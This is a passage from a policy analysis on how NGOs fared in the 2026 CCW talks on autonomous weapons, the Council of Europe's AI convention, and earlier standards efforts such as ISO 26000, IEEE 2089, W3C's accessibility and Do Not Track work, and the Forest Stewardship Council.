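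Delegates could not begin on schedule. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) traced the dispute to the rights of observers, who include NGOs and countries that have not joined the CCW. Organisers cancelled several formal meetings that week.

Russia had used this method before, in November 2024, when it agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if observers faced new restrictions. Members therefore had to hold their annual meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The following year, they kept the meeting to 31 minutes and skipped the general debate (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*).

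In 2026 the members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not formally review how the convention was working. The campaign had to stay out of many of the discussions, as Anews reported, so it lost much of its access in the week when access mattered most. Some governments had the same problem. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair on the last day over the exclusion of non-member countries.

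The final argument was over the verb "negotiate". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from Geneva that Russia refused to accept it. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told reporters only that some delegations had objected to the word, according to Yeni Şafak. Diplomats quoted in the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but thought the Americans, who also opposed binding rules, were trying to find wording everyone could accept.

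Early on Saturday morning, delegates agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will meet for ten days in 2027 and ten in 2028, whereas the seven states had wanted more than 20 days in a single year. The first session starts on 1 March 2027. In 2028 the experts are to report and recommend what legal form the instrument should take. Thöni explained in Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* that governments will write the text first and then decide whether to make it binding, voluntary or a mixture.

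A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, in a resolution that Russia itself had sponsored, and the committee produced a binding convention five years later. The choice of verb matters less than the fact that the members of the CCW, unlike the General Assembly in 2019, have left open what the work should produce.

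### An achievement or a watered-down mandate?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International described it as "pushing the can down the road" in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but thought the many countries in favour of negotiations had sent a strong signal.

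Comparing the new mandate with earlier ones gives some support to Nakamitsu's view. In 2021 governments agreed to consider possible measures, in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 to write the instrument. Each step brought them closer to a text they could adopt, and returning to a general discussion is harder once there is a draft. However, UN officials have an interest in showing that their disarmament talks still work.

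The campaign's assessment is more convincing on whether there should be binding rules, which the members have still not agreed on after 13 years of talks. Under the new mandate, the experts must also agree by consensus on what legal form to recommend, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028 as easily as either could in 2026. More than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference, according to the campaign, but they did not obtain a rule that would let a majority decide.

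Without a deal, the experts' talks would probably have stopped, because their old mandate was about to expire. That would have been a defeat for supporters of the CCW, but it would have given governments that wanted a treaty a good reason to negotiate elsewhere. With the deal in place, any reluctant government can say that the experts should be allowed to finish. A weak mandate may therefore delay a treaty longer than an open failure would have.

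### Should supporters of a treaty leave the CCW?

The argument for leaving is the one that worked for landmines, when friendly governments moved the talks to a forum without a veto. Human Rights Watch recommended an independent process as early as 2021, and before the 2026 conference Stop Killer Robots pointed to the General Assembly as an alternative. Bonnie Docherty, who advises Human Rights Watch and worked on the treaties on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Without a veto, a majority could also decide to admit observers.

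Leaving would also make stronger rules possible. The experts dropped the ban on unpredictable weapons because they needed everyone's agreement, and a conference of willing states could put it back. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, noted that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or build. Many medium-sized and small states could therefore acquire them, so a treaty that only those states joined might still limit real arsenals, unlike the nuclear ban.

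Russia and Britain both defend the CCW. Russia says that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, and it has an interest in keeping the talks in Geneva because it can block any decision there. Britain argues that the CCW suits the work because it combines legal, military and technical expertise. An outside treaty would also leave out most of the countries that are developing the weapons. *日本時事新聞* makes this argument from Japan's point of view, saying that Japan would accept limits while China, Russia and North Korea remained free of them.

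That objection applies to the CCW too, because a protocol binds only the states that join it. The ban on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, out of 128 CCW members. Russia could allow a protocol to be adopted and then refuse to ratify it. The advantage of staying in the CCW is that a text acceptable to the major military powers is more likely to affect what they do, although it will probably require little of them.

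Campaigners may also find it harder to stigmatise autonomous weapons than mines. Mines are easy to recognise, and their victims know what injured them. A drone may look the same whether a person or a computer chose the target, and public information often does not show how much a human was involved in an attack. A government outside the treaty could deny that it had used an autonomous weapon, and campaigners would struggle to prove otherwise.

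Several governments whose support a new treaty would need are hesitant. According to the Guardian, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement in November 2026. The countries that have just left the mine ban may also be reluctant to give up another weapon. Ukraine, however, was among the countries that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol.

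Leaving the CCW would also require a government to take the lead, as Canada did in 1996. The seven states that proposed negotiations are the obvious candidates, and one of them, Austria, drafted the mine ban. But they asked for negotiations inside the CCW, and they would have to persuade other governments to start a rival process while the experts are still writing.

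## How did civil society fare in the Council of Europe's AI convention?

On 17 May 2024, while governments in Geneva were still discussing autonomous weapons, the Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on AI, a binding treaty on AI in general. The Council is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. NGOs contributed to the preparatory work and attended the negotiations as observers, but governments kept them out of the group that wrote the text.

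### An open committee, then a closed one

The Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) did the preparatory work between 2019 and 2021. Only member states could take decisions. But NGOs, academics and companies could speak, submit text and join working groups, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study that draws on interviews with participants. In December 2021 CAHAI recommended rules that would apply to both public bodies and companies, with a category for "unacceptable" risks.

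That was close to what the NGOs wanted, but they already foresaw problems. In AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, four groups praised the Council for letting NGOs participate meaningfully but regretted "many Member States' clear intention to narrow the scope" of a future treaty. The pressure for a weaker text therefore did not come only from the United States.

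The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over from CAHAI in 2022 to negotiate the treaty. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists 21 organisations that kept their observer status from CAHAI, including Access Now, Human Rights Watch and the International Chamber of Commerce. CAI's mandate included helping to strengthen the "meaningful participation of civil society".

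According to the official record, CAI set up a drafting group at its second meeting, in September 2022, and limited it to potential parties to the treaty. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that the United States had "requested and obtained" closed drafting. An earlier Euractiv report, quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, said the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. It also claimed that CAI had never formally taken the decision, and that the secretariat, under American pressure, had recorded the proposal in the minutes as a decision. Euractiv's sources for this claim were anonymous, and the official record contradicts them.

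In January 2023, at the third meeting of the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), observers asked to join the drafting sessions. The committee took note of their concerns but decided "not to revise" its decision to exclude them, according to the record quoted in De Capitani's *The CoE Convention on AI*.

The United States, which has no vote in the Council of Europe, could help draft the treaty as a potential party, while the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, could not. The Icelandic parliamentarian who represented the Assembly could speak and submit wording only in the plenary meetings, she explains in her report, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024).

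Officials told Hoxtell that a states-only group would work faster and let governments speak candidly, because their positions had been leaking. The candour argument is reasonable, since delegates can explore compromises more easily in private. The speed argument is weaker, because much of the delay came from the European Commission, which told EU countries in August 2022 to stop engaging in the talks while it waited for its own negotiating mandate. Serious negotiations began only in spring 2023.

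Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* argues that the Council followed the precedent of its 2001 Cybercrime Convention, which promoted cooperation between police forces. The Council had other precedents to choose from. Civil society took part when the Council modernised its privacy convention, and NGOs took part in the UN group that drafted the disability convention.

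### What the excluded groups did next

In January 2023 Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, published the leaked first draft along with comments from governments, companies and NGOs. In February CAI itself published a revised draft, and it released two more that year. The leak probably made secrecy less useful, but Switzerland had already asked for publication in its written comments, so the groups don't deserve all the credit.

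Published drafts gave civil society groups specific text to criticise. In July 2023 eleven organisations wrote to CAI's chair and secretariat to ask for public impact assessments, criteria for banning some systems, independent oversight and no blanket exemptions, according to EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). In early 2024 the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) joined more than 90 organisations and academics in an open letter with only two demands. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* lists them as equal coverage of the public and private sectors, and no blanket exemptions for national security and defence.

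A similar letter went to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken. It suggested that if part of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should "take a derogation or exception" and let other countries keep the stronger rule. A trade association also wrote to Blinken on 24 January 2024, during a deadlocked CAI meeting, asking him to oppose any binding standards for private industry (SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024)). Companies said little inside the meetings. Hoxtell found that they had realised early on that the treaty would create few direct duties for them.

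NGOs could still comment in plenary meetings, but they often had to repeat their written comments aloud to be sure anyone had noticed them. The drafting group's documents were confidential, so NGOs couldn't ask their own members for advice on them. The last compromises on the treaty's scope reached the plenary with "no time for meaningful analysis and debate", according to Ævarsdóttir.

Contacts with friendly delegations are harder to trace. Campaigners wrote to the EU delegation, which, like them, wanted the treaty to cover companies. Government officials told Hoxtell that civil society's arguments had influenced negotiating positions and some of the treaty's wording. The officials had little reason to exaggerate the influence of groups they had shut out, although they may have wanted to make the process look more inclusive than it was.

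After CAI finished the text in March 2024, the groups turned to the Parliamentary Assembly, which the Council's ministers had asked for an opinion. The Conference of INGOs, which represents international NGOs at the Council, proposed amendments, and Amnesty International sent recommendations on 11 April. Ævarsdóttir wrote that she had based her amendments partly on such proposals. Among other things, she wanted a narrower security exemption and new articles on whistleblowers and on health and the environment. She regretted the compromise on companies but thought reopening it was unrealistic.

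The ministers' deputies approved the draft on 30 April. The adopted treaty kept the security exemption and still left health and the environment out of its list of principles. The Assembly was a willing ally of civil society and had called since 2020 for a treaty that covered companies, but it could only advise, and governments had already reached a deal.

### Three demands, from draft to treaty

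The Council of Europe (2023) published its last negotiating draft of that year on 18 December, which still listed options for several disputed clauses. Comparing it with the adopted text shows what changed during the final closed sessions.

| Demand | December 2023 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage of companies | Three options, one of which covered everyone equally | Full duties for public bodies and companies acting for them. Each party chooses how to address risks from other companies |
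| No blanket exemption for national security | Four options, one of which allowed only necessary restrictions | Exemption for activities related to national security interests |
| Independent monitoring | Meetings of the parties and independent national oversight, but no duty to report | The same, plus regular reports by each party |

Successive drafts' treatment of private companies moved closer to what civil society groups wanted, then further from it. The first draft, from 2022, covered only AI systems operated by the public sector, according to Statewatch. The draft that CAI discussed in early 2023 had one chapter on public authorities and another on "goods, facilities, and services", according to the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) in *Council of Europe Committee on AI completes a first reading*. By December, covering private companies and public authorities equally was one of the options.

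Civil society groups had campaigned for this, but the EU, which had joined the talks in January 2023, wanted it too. The EU's AI Act was going to regulate companies anyway, so the Commission didn't need NGOs to persuade it.

The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Before the final meeting, governments considered covering companies unless a country declared an opt-out, but the drafting group dropped this idea. The adopted text requires each party to address the risks from private companies and to declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles to them or by "other appropriate measures".

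Hoxtell calls this an "opt-in", which is accurate for the principles, but a country that does not opt in still has a general duty to address the risks. The groups did not get equal coverage, only a vague duty and a public declaration, and Hoxtell credits the Commission with winning the declaration. If the groups influenced this clause, it may have been mainly through CAHAI, where they took part in the work that led to the recommendation of equal coverage.

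The option in the December draft closest to the groups' demand let a party restrict the treaty's application only where "necessary to protect essential national security interests". Under the adopted text, a party need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whether or not the exemption is necessary. Both texts exclude matters of national defence.

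The exemption comes "with the understanding" that security activities comply with international law, including human rights law. Hoxtell describes this wording as a victory for civil society. But all four options in the December draft already referred to human rights law, and three of them made compliance an explicit condition, introduced by "if". The groups may have helped get the reference into an earlier draft or keep it there, but the final wording is weaker than the options it replaced. Ævarsdóttir adds that parties don't have to report on their use of this exemption.

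The large delegations also took different positions on national security than on companies. According to Hoxtell's interviewees, the United States wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on their use of AI for surveillance and other security purposes. The EU refused because its member states had insisted on excluding security from the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. De Capitani, a trustee of CAIDP's European branch, suggests instead that the United States and its allies wanted security excluded.

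The interviewees may have portrayed American policy too favorably, but Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* also attributes the exemptions to the Commission's wish to match the AI Act. If this account is right, the groups needed the EU's support against the United States on companies and American support against the EU on security. They could have learned this more easily with a seat in the drafting group.

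The text improved most on civil society's demand for monitoring. The December draft already required each country to have at least one independent oversight mechanism and provided for a Conference of the Parties, a periodic meeting of the countries that join. The adopted treaty also requires each party to report to the conference within two years of joining and regularly after that, including on what it does about private companies. The conference must also adopt its rules of procedure within a year of the treaty taking effect.

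The groups wanted independent oversight and enforcement, but the conference consists of governments, and its recommendations are not binding. Ævarsdóttir explains that the reporting duty was part of the compromise on companies. It may have been compensation for governments that wanted stronger coverage, so it is difficult to credit the groups with more than keeping the subject under discussion.

Hoxtell also credits civil society with the treaty's requirement to assess AI's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Civil society may deserve less credit for this, because CAI was already working on a risk assessment method in 2022. It more plausibly won the additional language on environmental impacts in the explanatory report, the official commentary on the treaty. This gain has some value because the European Court of Human Rights could consult the commentary when it interprets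 the treaty. But the groups lost the December draft's separate articles on whistleblowers and on health and the environment, as well as its reference to human review of AI decisions.

### Did closed talks and weaker terms bring in other countries?

Governments had a serious argument for accepting a weaker treaty. AI companies sell their products across borders, and many of the largest are American. A strict treaty among European states would have changed little for the EU's members, which would have the AI Act anyway. Germany, France and Spain were among the governments that put wide participation ahead of an ambitious text, and CAI's chair, Thomas Schneider, thought the treaty had to be "binding yet flexible". The United States, Israel and Britain signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

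The weaker terms on companies probably made these signatures possible. American negotiators had said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, because Congress had given the administration no broader authority. The groups had suggested an exception for the United States, which would have preserved a stronger rule for everyone else. But De Capitani, who opposed the concessions, reported before the last meeting that neither the Americans nor the Canadians seemed ready to sign even with an opt-out. An opt-out would also have embarrassed the United States by forcing it to exempt its companies openly from a human rights treaty.

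There is less evidence that closing the drafting group was necessary. The Americans objected to what the treaty would require, and NGOs in the room could not have voted on that. Their presence might have made it politically harder to drop equal coverage, which would have pleased the groups but could have cost some signatures. Governments might also have made the same deal privately. The argument about participation also doesn't explain the security exemption, if the Americans did want security covered.

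### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories to the treaty as of 23 October 2026: 15 Council of Europe members, the EU, and five countries outside the Council (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). The Council of Europe says in a leaflet that the signatories include all G7 members, which is true if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy.

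Only the EU has ratified the convention. It did so on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so even if its ratification counts towards the five, four more are needed. Until the convention enters into force, there is no Conference of the Parties and no duty to report.

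The concessions have therefore produced signatures from outside Europe but no commitments to be fully bound. They don't seem to have caused the delay, though, since Norway, Iceland and Switzerland haven't ratified either. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), drawing on work by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests that domestic procedures are slowing some governments and others may worry that the conference will gradually limit their freedom to make their own AI rules.

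Three parties have declared how they will deal with private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", although the Parliamentary Assembly had urged all Council members to apply the principles in full. Britain, Switzerland and the other signatories must choose by the time they ratify. NGOs can therefore ask each of these governments for the coverage of private companies that they failed to secure in the treaty.

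## What have public-interest groups won in earlier standards work?

NGOs could speak at the Council of Europe's AI talks but not join the drafting. Standards bodies have often let public-interest groups draft, and a few have held the editor's post. The results range from a text that governments wrote into law to a specification that almost nobody used.

### Who prevails in ISO and IEC?

In one survey, 93% of European company experts thought standards should be made primarily at the international level, but only 52% of the American experts agreed. Büthe and Mattli (2010) found this puzzling in *Standards for global markets* because Europe and the United States are about equally powerful. If power decided what ISO and IEC adopt, American firms should have had no more reason to complain than European ones.

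Their explanation is that some countries' standards systems fit the international one better than others. ISO and IEC committees decide a standard's scope early and don't normally reopen settled questions, so a firm has little influence on a project unless it hears about it early. Committees also try to accommodate a country's technical objections, but this is harder if people from that country disagree. Most European countries have a single national standards body that passes news to firms and combines their views into one position. The United States has several hundred competing standards organisations, which make money by selling their own standards and share what they know only with their members.

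The survey, from 2001 and 2002, collected 1,385 responses from firms in five industries in the United States and four European countries. By the public enquiry stage, 83% of European firms typically knew about a new standard that affected them, compared with less than 70% of American firms. Most firms in both regions said that getting involved, and doing so early, was important when they succeeded in changing a draft. With other factors held constant, a firm's size had no effect on how often it took part.

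Firms may get involved more where they expect to win, so the survey alone can't prove that early involvement works. Accounting standards offer a better test. In accounting, American institutions are the coordinated ones and American interests tend to prevail, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), which summarizes the two scholars' later book. American power can't easily explain why Americans do well in accounting but badly in product standards.

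The survey covered only firms, but by the same theory a public-interest group with one or two experts should probably follow one standard from the first proposal instead of commenting on ten at the enquiry stage, and it should give technical reasons for what it wants. A single national voice is less certain to help such a group. A consumer group in Germany or Sweden may hear about a project early, but the national position also has to satisfy industry, which usually sends far more people. If industry prevails at home, the unified national position will work against the group.

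The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2002), an American advocacy group, reached a similar view after sending people to internet standards bodies. It found that public-interest groups lacked the knowledge, time, money and experience to take part. Groups have tried to get around these shortages by obtaining reserved places, bringing their own text, joining an industry consortium or founding a rival body.

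### Balanced seats: ISO 26000

Social responsibility was an unusual subject for ISO because it concerns how an organisation treats its workers, customers and neighbours. ISO set up a working group in late 2004 and designed it so that companies would not dominate. *Developing the future ISO SR 26000 Standard* (2007), by SOMO, a Dutch centre that studies multinational companies, lists six categories of members: industry, government, labour, consumers, NGOs, and a mixed group that included researchers and consultants. Its committee leaders worked in pairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The Swedish and Brazilian standards bodies shared the secretariat (ISO, 2013).

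This gave NGOs a recognised place, but they still needed money to take part and a national standards body to nominate their experts. About 500 experts took part, and the working group held eight plenary meetings in different countries between 2005 and 2010. Even with balanced membership, the discussion could be unbalanced if some members couldn't afford to travel.

ISO 26000 came out in November 2010 and covers subjects including human rights, labour practices, the environment and consumer issues. It contains guidance but no requirements, so ISO says nobody can be certified to it. An auditor can't confirm that a company follows the standard, and a campaigner can't show that a company has broken it. *ISO*, a guide by the human-rights federation FIDH, says the standard aims to encourage organisations to go beyond what the law requires.

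As with treaties, the mandate settled an important question before the new participants arrived. ISO's management ruled out certification when it approved the project, before the balanced working group started drafting. The NGOs had a say in almost everything else, but the lack of certification limited how much the standard would matter. They may have won such a broad text because companies knew no auditor would check them against it. Certification would have had drawbacks too, since a company with a poor record could have bought an audit and advertised the result.

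### A charity's own text: IEEE 2089

The 5Rights Foundation is a British charity that campaigns for children's rights online. It took its principles for technology companies to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association with more than half a million members that also publishes standards. IEEE approved a standards project based on these principles in June 2019. Individual experts voted on the draft, so 5Rights did not have to win over any national standards bodies.

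The agenda for the first working group meeting, published by IEEE (2019), is on the charity's letterhead. Beeban Kidron, the charity's founder and a member of the House of Lords, became the group's vice chair. She was already known in the field. Slides published by IFIP TC12, an international computing group, call her the "architect" of Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, a set of data-protection rules for online services that children use. She also had an ally inside IEEE. According to IEEE's transcript of the launch event, she thanked Konstantinos Karachalios, the head of its standards arm, for encouraging and championing the work.

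The project was small. The published standard, IEEE (2021), lists 26 working group members and 11 people who voted on the final draft. Six of those 11 had also been in the working group, including all four of its officers. IEEE approved the text in November 2021, less than two and a half years after approving the project. The standard's full title ends with "Based on the 5Rights Principles for Children".

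The IEEE standard on risks to children is one of the clearest cases of a coalition supplying the text of a standard. 5Rights had helped start the project, so it did not need early information about it. The standard describes processes a company can use to identify and reduce the risks its service poses to children, but IEEE notes that use of the standard is "wholly voluntary".

5Rights then tried to bring the text closer to EU law. In September 2023 CEN and CENELEC published a version of it as a workshop agreement, *Age appropriate digital services framework*. The group that adapted it included 5Rights, the children's network Eurochild, universities, law firms and a company that certifies age checks. They added more detail on risk assessment and minimum standards for checking users' ages. But a workshop agreement needs only the approval of the workshop's participants, whereas a European standard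 has to pass a vote of the national standards bodies. 5Rights Foundation's *CEN-CENELEC adopts key guidance for companies to design for children* urged the Commission to request a full standard.

Two years later the European Commission published its *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), which cover how online platforms should protect children under the Digital Services Act. According to the guidelines, following technical standards may be one way for platforms to go beyond the measures they describe. A footnote lists the workshop agreement alongside documents from several national authorities and the OECD. This recognition is useful, but it gives companies no presumption of conformity, and even a platform that follows the guidelines in full does not automatically comply with the law.

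5Rights seems to have gained more from the speed of this route than from its legal effect. It had a published standard to show officials while they were working out what the law required, and it later joined JTC 21's work on AI. A group that started with a formal European standard would have needed far more allies and might not have reached a vote in that time.

### Inside an industry consortium

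The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for web pages and browsers. Companies, universities and NGOs join as paying members, and W3C can also invite individual experts. Most of its large members are technology companies. Its working groups look for consensus, partly because W3C cannot make anyone use its standards, as Rossi explains in *What Rules the Internet?* (2020), a study of W3C's work on privacy.

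**Accessibility.** W3C started its Web Accessibility Initiative in 1997, with money from governments and companies, and published the first Web Content Accessibility Guidelines in 1999. The guidelines ask developers, for example, to describe images in text that a blind person's software can read aloud. Two of the three editors came from the Trace Center, a university group in Wisconsin that worked on technology for disabled people and had already compiled its own guidelines. As at IEEE, people who cared about the subject arrived with much of the text already written.

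Governments made the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines binding for many websites. American federal agencies have had to follow version 2.0 since 2018, and the EU's harmonised standard for public-sector websites includes version 2.1. Disability groups also went to court. In 2008 the retailer Target agreed to pay $6 million to settle a lawsuit by the National Federation of the Blind over the retailer's website. However, the guidelines have not made the web accessible. Automated tests of a million popular home pages still find errors on more than nine in ten.

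**Do Not Track** was a signal that a browser could send to a website to show that the user did not want to be tracked. About a hundred people from dozens of companies and several countries attended a W3C workshop on the idea in 2011 (Doty, *Web Tracking and User Privacy Workshop*). W3C set up a working group later that year. Advertising companies joined mostly because the US Federal Trade Commission had more or less endorsed the project. Sid Stamm, an engineer at the browser maker Mozilla, told Rossi that the industry took this as a warning to agree on something or have the regulator decide.

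The group needed one document on how browsers should send the signal and another on what websites should do when they received it. The first was fairly easy, but members working on the second spent from 2011 to 2013 arguing about what "tracking" meant. Privacy advocates and European regulators wanted companies to stop collecting the data. A weaker definition would have let companies keep collecting it as long as they stopped showing personalised adverts. Members also disagreed about whether a site that recorded only its own visitors' behaviour was tracking them. Many advocates thought an engineer from Adobe, which had advertising interests, had opened the debate over definitions to delay a consensus.

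The advocates lost even though they held posts in the group. The group's second document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), lists two people from the Center for Democracy and Technology among its editors. One of them, Justin Brookman, became a co-chair of the group in 2013, alongside people from Intel and Adobe. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented the advertising industry, had just quit, as had the previous co-chair, Peter Swire. The group then polled its members on what to do next, and by Consumer Watchdog's account, Microsoft, Brookman and the Intel co-chair wanted to continue.

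The final Do Not Track specification required little of browsers or websites. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) says that an ordinary browser must leave the signal off until the user chooses otherwise. It defines tracking as collecting data about a user across different contexts, which excludes what a site learns from its own visitors, and it sets no rules for what a website must do when it receives the signal. In 2015, European data-protection authorities sent the working group a list of changes that would let the signal count as consent under EU law, but Rossi found that the group did not adopt most of them.

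W3C closed the group in January 2019, citing a lack of adoption (Jia, 2019). An earlier W3C privacy project, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, had ended in much the same way in 2006.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, joined the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 2013 to oppose Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard for playing copy-protected video in browsers. People from Google, Microsoft and Netflix had written it. American law can make it illegal to get around copy protection even for a lawful purpose, such as looking for security flaws. EFF eventually proposed, as a compromise, that W3C publish the standard if members promised not to sue people who got around the protection for lawful purposes.

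Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web and directed W3C, approved the standard in July 2017 without that promise. EFF appealed and forced a vote of the members, who approved the standard by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions. EFF resigned in September, when W3C published it. Excluding abstentions, 35% of the votes were against. That share would have blocked the standard in ISO, where a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are negative, although ISO's voters are national bodies and might have voted differently.

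Even a victory might have changed little, because the main browsers already supported the technology and Netflix was using it. Members could have kept it from becoming a W3C standard by voting no, but the vote could not have removed it from browsers.

### Why did accessibility succeed where tracking failed?

Public-interest experts helped write both the accessibility guidelines and the tracking documents in the same consortium. Legal backing, cost to firms and sustained staffing are the usual explanations for their different outcomes. The copy-protection case and Global Privacy Control, a later privacy signal, help test these explanations.

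| Case | Legal backing | Cost to firms | Staffing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility guidelines | Binding for many websites | Extra design work | Permanent W3C programme | In law, unevenly followed |
| Do Not Track | Duty to disclose in California, no duty to obey | Less income from targeted adverts | Advocates as editors and co-chair, few W3C staff later | Abandoned |
| Global Privacy Control | Duty to obey in California | Less income from selling data | Developed outside the W3C tracking group | Firms must honour it there |
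| Promise not to sue over copy protection | None | Loss of a legal threat | EFF took part for four years | Rejected |

Sustained staffing is the weakest of the three explanations. W3C's accessibility programme has had its own staff since the 1990s, which must have helped it keep updating a long technical document. The tracking group had much less support by the end. W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016) allotted it a tenth of one W3C employee's time, or about half a day a week. But the advertisers had left more than three years earlier, so the low staffing was probably more a result of the group's failure than a cause. The group also lasted over seven years, and advocates held important posts for part of that time.

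The cost to companies explains more about why some of these efforts succeeded and others failed. Making a website accessible takes extra work, but the company can still sell the same products, perhaps to more people. Do Not Track would have cost advertising companies part of their income if many users had switched it on. Those companies had to both agree to the standard and implement it, so they had good reason to prolong the debate. Cost was not the only factor, since companies also refused EFF's proposal, which would have required no new technology, because they valued being able to sue.

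Legal backing seems to matter most, and the best evidence is the contrast between two privacy signals, Do Not Track and the newer Global Privacy Control. Both work in much the same way, with a browser telling each site what the user wants, but California requires businesses to treat Global Privacy Control as a request not to sell the user's data. IDESG's *Do Not Track*, a wiki page by an online-identity group, dates this requirement to July 2021. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state that included ignoring the signal. California's 2013 law on Do Not Track only required websites to disclose how they responded to it, so a site could lawfully ignore the signal as long as it said so.

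The law also has to leave companies without an easier way to comply. Since 2009 EU law has required websites to get consent before storing tracking data on a user's device, and the fines became much larger in 2018. Supporters of Do Not Track hoped companies would adopt the signal to meet these rules, and W3C twice extended the group's work partly for this reason. But the rules did not require any particular technology, and many websites used pop-up consent notices instead, often following a framework the online advertising industry had written for itself.

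These explanations are linked. Legislators may have found it easier to make accessibility compulsory because it threatened nobody's main source of income. Discrimination law also protected disabled people, which gave governments a reason to act and campaigners a reason to sue. Even when a sympathetic editor writes a clear standard, someone else has to make companies follow it. Privacy campaigners in California got their law by threatening the legislature with a ballot initiative, entirely outside the standards body.

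### A rival body: the Forest Stewardship Council

Some groups have given up on the existing bodies and founded their own. Büthe and Mattli note that standards can also come from private groups that compete until buyers settle on one. For example, environmental groups, timber companies and organisations of forest communities founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, a year after governments at the Rio summit failed to agree on a forest treaty. Its purpose was to certify well-managed forests and let sellers label the wood.

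The founders of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) wrote the organisation's rules as well as its standard, so they could limit the advantage of having more members. FSC's members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber, and each chamber has a third of the votes. Within each chamber, members from richer countries and members from poorer countries have equal weight as groups. A thousand timber companies could join without getting a larger share of the votes than the environmental groups. Unlike the NGOs that worked on ISO 26000, the founders could also have independent auditors check whether a forest met the standard.

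No law required anyone to buy wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), but large retailers could require it from their suppliers. In 1999, after a long campaign by the Rainforest Action Network, the American chain Home Depot promised to give preference to certified wood. Landowners with no interest in FSC's principles might still seek certification to keep such a customer. Pressure on a few well-known retailers therefore provided some of the incentive to follow the standard that legislation had provided for accessibility.

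The timber industry responded with its own labels. American paper and timber companies started the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in the mid-1990s, and European forest owners founded what is now PEFC in 1999. PEFC recognises national schemes, including the American one, and covers much more forest than FSC does. Environmental groups have long complained that these schemes are weaker and that most shoppers can't tell the labels apart. A landowner who finds FSC too strict can choose another scheme and still sell timber with a green label.

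FSC nevertheless changed what its competitors did. The American scheme at first relied on companies' own reports and later added independent audits, which it would have had less reason to do without a stricter label to compete with. If the industry created these schemes only because of FSC, part of whatever they achieve is FSC's doing. But FSC's founders controlled only their own standard and could not stop others from writing less demanding ones. The rival schemes gave retailers an easier way to satisfy campaigners, and FSC might have certified more forest without them.

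## Who writes the standards for the EU AI Act, and how did small groups get posts there?

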